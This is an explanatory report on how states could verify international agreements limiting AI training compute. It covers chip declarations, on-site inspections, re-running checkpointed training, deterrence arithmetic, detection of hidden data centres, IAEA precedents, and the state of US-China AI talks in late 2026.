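For a general-purpose model, the customer's identity may be the best evidence of intent. Investigators would want to see the contract and learn who received the weights and which systems now run the model. They may have to keep checking after training ends, because a company can train a model for its chatbot and license it to an army a year later.

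*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes techniques that let customers supply some of this evidence by proving specific facts about a job while keeping its code and data confidential. For example, a customer might prove that it trained a model only on an approved set of crop photographs. The customer would have to cooperate, and someone would first have to check what was in the approved set.

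## Declarations and inspections

An inspector can do more than an outside observer if the operator cooperates. The operator can declare what chips it has, where they are and what they run, and the inspector can then test those statements instead of guessing at motives. For example, if an operator falsely declared that 10,000 B200s spent November training a weather model, several kinds of evidence would contradict the declaration.

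*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared work happened as described and follows the rules, and that there is no undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. A declaration makes the first task much easier but helps less with the second, because a state that hides a data centre won't declare it.

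### From an inventory to a surprise visit

Suppose two rival states ban training runs above a certain size, and one of them declares a data centre with 10,000 B200s. Inspectors could check the declaration in five steps.

Inspectors would start by comparing the declared inventory, a list of chip serial numbers, with the manufacturer's sales records. They would ask about any chip that the manufacturer sold to the country but nobody has declared, and about any serial number that appears on two sites' lists.

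Next, inspectors visit the site, count the chips and install cameras so that nobody can remove chips unseen. This could begin immediately if states allowed it, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. IAPS rates on-site inspections as established but invasive, while video inspections are intrusive mainly during setup. If the operator has several sites, inspectors should visit them all on the same day so that the operator can't move servers between sites to have them counted twice.

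The third step is to test a random sample of the servers, in case some are dummies. The chance of finding at least one false chip is

1 − (1 − share of false chips)^(number of chips tested)

If 1% of the chips are falsely declared, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A site with 100,000 chips would need about the same sample size. But if only 0.1% are falsely declared, a sample of 300 has a 26% chance of including one, so sampling is much better at finding large frauds than small ones.

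Fourth, inspectors re-run some of the declared work. During a training run, the operator regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. It gives the inspectors a *hash* of each checkpoint, a short number that would change if anyone altered the file but doesn't reveal what is in it. Months later, the inspectors pick a few intervals between checkpoints at random. The operator supplies the files, and the inspectors check them against the hashes, repeat the training for those intervals and compare the results. The operator hands over the hashes before it knows which intervals the inspectors will choose, so it can't prepare honest records for those intervals alone.

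*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing and timestamping all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic.

Re-running work has two weaknesses. An operator may be able to design code or data that passes a partial re-run while hiding something else, and Baker and colleagues list tests for this as an open research problem. A successful re-run also doesn't show that the other chips were doing what the operator said, so inspectors add up the chip-hours. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can account for 90% of them, the remaining 720,000 a month would be enough to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about nine days, assuming B200s at 30% of their maximum 8-bit speed. A run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations would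 take more than eight months. Whether a 10% gap matters therefore depends on the size of run the agreement bans.

The last step is a visit to a suspect site that nobody has declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand such a visit on another member's territory, but none did in the convention's first 25 years. A government that demands a visit and finds nothing is embarrassed, and it may face a similar demand itself. An AI agreement could have the same problem, especially if an operator can empty a small server room in a few hours.

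### Six layers of checks

Drawing on 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. They argue that a full version of any layer could verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of their work for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that one side may not trust |
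| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total computing, and trusted computers re-run some declared work | Unsolved technical problems, and a need for separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
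| Interviews | Inspectors compare what different employees tell them | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use agents, hacking and intercepted messages | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

Some of the layers could fail together, although Baker and colleagues call them "largely independent". One small, loyal team could defeat all three layers that depend on people. Taps and sensors could both miss a violation if inspectors analyse the readings from both on the same compromised computers. Baker and colleagues also limit their study to uses of thousands of chips over several months, so the layers are not meant to catch something like Chang Guang's 16 chips.

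### What could start now

Three of the main studies agree that states could begin some checks soon, though they differ on how much those checks would establish.

| Study | Possible now | Needs new equipment | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence, which give some assurance | Secure chips, network taps and sensors | Depends on research progress |
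| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Chip counts, cameras, interviews and whistleblower programmes | Mutually trusted data centres, and secure processors attached to AI chips | Less than two years to design and test one such processor, but years for most other methods |
| Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* | Agreements to pool AI resources | Monitoring devices in data centres, and a data centre that all parties have verified | A few years of serious effort |

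*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more optimistic about the near term than Harack and colleagues, because physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Harack and colleagues say that states can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately assume a hard case, in which developers can train large models across many small sites and an agreement might have to cover even secret military work. Under those conditions, a state is unlikely to give inspectors the access that would replace the missing equipment.

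The estimate of less than two years dates from November 2024. Kimpson, Baker and Graham reported in 2026 that hardware able to protect and sign a chip's readings still didn't exist. This is a reason not to count the two years from the estimate's publication, but it doesn't show the estimate was wrong, because the estimate assumed that someone had decided to build the project.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya wants a verification system that could be added to existing data centres in weeks or months, using parts already on the market. Ideally it would cost less than 1% as much as the hardware it monitors. These are design goals in a working draft, and nobody has yet shown that a complete system can meet them.

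*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that inspections can't provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a four-level framework for AI audits, whose highest level combines short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for active deception. The framework's developers called its highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

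### Combining the checks

Suppose three checks have 50%, 40% and 30% chances of detecting a violation. If they are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 21%, so together they have a 79% chance of detecting it. But if the two weaker checks detect only violations that the strongest would also detect, the combined chance is still 50%.

The truth will often be in between, because some violators are more skilled than others. Suppose 40% of violators can evade all three checks. For the checks to have the same overall success rates, they must catch 83%, 67% and 50% of the remaining violators. If the checks are independent for that group, together they catch 97% of it, which is only 58% of all violators.

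States can do better than 79% by choosing checks that miss different violations. In principle, the three checks could find every violation if each caught the ones the others missed. A camera that records servers leaving the building and an engineer who knows about a secret contract therefore work better together than two power meters.

Adding checks also increases false alarms. If three independent checks each wrongly flag 5% of compliant sites, about 14% of compliant sites will be flagged at least once. States would have to agree in advance how to investigate an alarm, or extra checks could lead to more accusations against honest operators.

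### The price of getting caught

An agreement doesn't need perfect detection if violators have enough to lose. Cankaya borrows a condition from cryptography, under which cheating doesn't pay if

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

Suppose a secret training run is worth $1 billion to a state, and being caught would cost it $1.5 billion in sanctions and lost trade. If the three checks are independent and the chance of detection is 79%, the expected cost is about $1.19 billion, so the run isn't worth the risk. If they aren't independent and the chance is only 50%, the expected cost is $750 million and the run is worthwhile.

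The same calculation helps explain why smuggling continues. The batch that sold for $103 million brought in about $53 million more than it was worth. If a smuggler expected to make that much and saw a 25% chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed $212 million for the deal to lose money on average. Few front companies have that much to lose, although the people behind them can go to prison.

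Detection also has to lead to consequences. Cankaya points out that a mismatched hash doesn't show whether someone cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory, or the inspectors' software malfunctioned. If the state in the first example expects to explain away four out of ten detections as malfunctions, the expected cost falls from $1.19 billion to about $710 million, and cheating becomes worthwhile again. But if the other side treats every bug as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree on a procedure that gradually reveals more information until they can tell a technical error from cheating.

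A government might also value a secret model so highly that no realistic penalty would deter it. In that case, the checks would have to find the violation early enough to stop it.

### Does finding hidden sites fail first?

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: monitoring known facilities, tracking newly made chips, and finding hidden ones. They argue that as a violation requires less computing, finding hidden chips is the first task to fail. Inspectors can monitor a known chip whether it is housed with 100 others or 100,000. New chips come from a few factories, which depend on a single maker of the most advanced lithography machines and three suppliers of high-bandwidth memory. But smaller hidden sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are more buildings of that size to search.

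The argument depends on how small a site can be and still matter. Eight proposals for international agreements appear in the study, and four of them set a limit for a single training run, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. This table shows how long a hidden cluster would need to reach such a limit if it ran at 30% of the H100's maximum 8-bit speed:

| Hidden cluster | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
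|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 195 days | 5 years | More than 500 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 20 days | 195 days | 53 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 2 days | 20 days | 5 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 5 hours | 2 days | 195 days |

Under the lowest limit, a violator could break the agreement in under three weeks with a cluster that needs about 1 MW, which satellites would probably miss. Under the highest limit, a violator who wanted results within a year would need more than 50,000 H100s, which would be difficult to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten are right about strict limits, but finding hidden sites is a much smaller problem under loose ones. They expect limits to fall over time, because better algorithms will let developers build the same capabilities with less computing power.

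They make other optimistic assumptions about the tasks they consider easier. They treat known facilities as controllable because someone could always cut the power. That would stop a violation, but a state is unlikely to shut down a working data centre because a rival is suspicious. They also don't model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Huawei's chips come from factories that Beijing controls, so tracking the chips would require access to those factories or trust in Chinese records.

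If states tracked all new chips, hidden chips would become less of a problem over time. Inspectors would have to find only those hidden before the agreement began, which would gradually fail or fall behind newer chips. But better algorithms could outweigh this by making old chips more useful.

### The IAEA's broader conclusion

The IAEA's inspectors missed Iraq's undeclared enrichment project before 1991. In response, the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997. The protocol gives inspectors more information and wider access in states that accept it. If a state has both this protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the agency can conclude that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities, which it calls the *broader conclusion*.

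To draw the broader conclusion, the agency must find no sign that anyone diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. Without the protocol, it draws a conclusion only about declared material. In recent years it has drawn the broader conclusion for a little over half of the states that have both agreements. The conclusion applies to a particular period and does not cover what a government intends to do later. Because it rests on finding no such signs, its reliability depends on how thoroughly the agency searched.

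No international agency collects declarations of AI chips, and no treaty says what a state would have to declare. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their GPU imports and power use, which could provide some of the data, but only to Malaysia. There is also no agreement on what quantity matters. The IAEA uses eight kilograms for plutonium, roughly the amount at which it can't rule out a bomb, whereas the highest proposed limit for AI training is 1,000 times the lowest.

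The word "peaceful" would also be harder to apply to AI chips than to nuclear material. Most states have promised not to build nuclear weapons, but far fewer have promised to keep AI out of their armed forces. Because a chip could lawfully do military work, an AI agency could at most conclude that it had found no undeclared chips or prohibited work.

The United States and China have never accepted comprehensive nuclear safeguards. As recognised nuclear-weapon states, they have voluntary agreements with the IAEA that cover only the facilities they offer for inspection. An AI agreement between them would therefore require a kind of access that neither has accepted for its own nuclear programme.

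### What the inspected party risks

Operators have good reasons to fear inspections. A model with a trillion weights can fit on a single hard drive, so an inspector could steal it. An inspector who sees how an operator connects its chips may also learn something that took years to develop. Inspecting a military's chips could reveal which targets its models recognise. Governments can also point to 1999, when American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's government.

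Harack and colleagues call this the "transparency-security tradeoff", because the openness that shows compliance may also make a state less secure. One response is to let inspectors get answers without seeing the evidence. They might ask whether any training run in November exceeded 10²⁵ operations. Computers in an isolated room would then check the operator's records against the earlier hashes and release only a "yes" or "no".

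Each side then has to trust the computers in the room. Security features in existing chips can restrict them to approved code and keep the data hidden, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that these chips may not withstand an attack by a powerful state. Cankaya instead proposes that both sides supply equipment, repeat the calculation on each and compare the answers, so that a forged result would have to appear on both. The operator would also receive a copy of everything the monitoring devices send out, so it could check for stolen information. A *zero-knowledge proof*, a mathematical way to prove a statement without revealing anything else, could eventually replace some of this equipment, but Cankaya doesn't consider the technology ready.

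Enough yes-or-no answers can reveal secrets. Twenty well-chosen questions can distinguish about a million possibilities (2²⁰), so an inspector with no limit on questions could narrow down a model's size and design. The parties would have to agree on the questions beforehand and limit how often inspectors could ask them.

Some restrictions need no access to code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A chatbot could still send out its answers, because text takes little bandwidth, but a large training run would be impractical because the groups would have to keep exchanging updates to billions of weights. An army might accept this more readily than an inspection of its models. However, the limit on outside connections would have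 to be very tight to stop training methods designed for slow connections.

A government may also object on grounds of sovereignty, refusing foreign control over its computers even if it has no secrets to protect. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could itself concentrate power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, such as disabling chips.

### Openness and refusal

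An operator could also invite inspectors without a treaty. Suppose 40% of honest operators would accept an inspection, compared with 10% of those with a concealed purpose. If the prior probability of a concealed purpose is 2%, accepting lowers it to 0.5%, while refusing raises it only to 3%. Refusal is weak evidence here because most honest operators would refuse too.

Better privacy could make refusing an inspection stronger evidence of dishonesty. If inspectors learned only a yes-or-no answer, perhaps 95% of honest operators would accept, compared with 20% of dishonest ones. A refusal would then have a likelihood ratio of 16 (80% against 5%) and raise the probability that an operator is dishonest from 2% to 25%. Privacy-preserving checks would therefore protect honest operators and make it harder for dishonest ones to use privacy as an excuse to refuse.

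An invitation to inspect is weak evidence of compliance if the operator chooses what the inspectors see. A violator could host a tour of one hall on a date it picked nearly as easily as a compliant company could. The invitation would be much stronger evidence if inspectors could choose among all the company's sites the evening before and test random servers.

A government that has abandoned its weapons programme may still obstruct inspectors, so obstruction alone does not prove that a programme exists. Iraq had ended its nuclear programme but spent years obstructing inspectors. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to keep some doubt about his weapons, partly to deter Iran. South Africa, by contrast, gave the IAEA unusually broad access to sites and records after announcing in 1993 that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons.

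Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make refusing an inspection a violation in itself, or presume that a state that refuses has broken the main rules, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. This gives states a strong reason to cooperate, so a state that is following the rules is less likely to refuse. But because the presumption is a legal rule, an analyst still has to ask why a particular state refused.

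### US-China talks

As of early December 2026, no public AI agreement between the United States and China included verification. Neither country had publicly promised to declare chips, admit inspectors or let the other re-run its work.

The US and China have agreed mainly to keep talking. In September they agreed on a channel for AI safety incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Exchanging methods would help if the two countries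 ever wanted to test each other's models, but it would not give either side access to them.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported more generally that Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both accounts. In its summary of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

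The next day Trump said he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not say what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the military understanding.

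That understanding would be especially hard to verify. Counting chips can't show whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or simply pressed a button. Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons to have only "limited" verifiability even after five years of serious effort.

The incident channel is more promising, though modest. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected it to cover notifications of serious incidents, and did not expect talks on comprehensive rules for AI. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant, said each government would first need to require its own companies to report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to share. If Washington told Beijing that an American AI agent had broken into a Chinese computer, Chinese investigators could check the claim against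 their own logs without visiting an American data centre.
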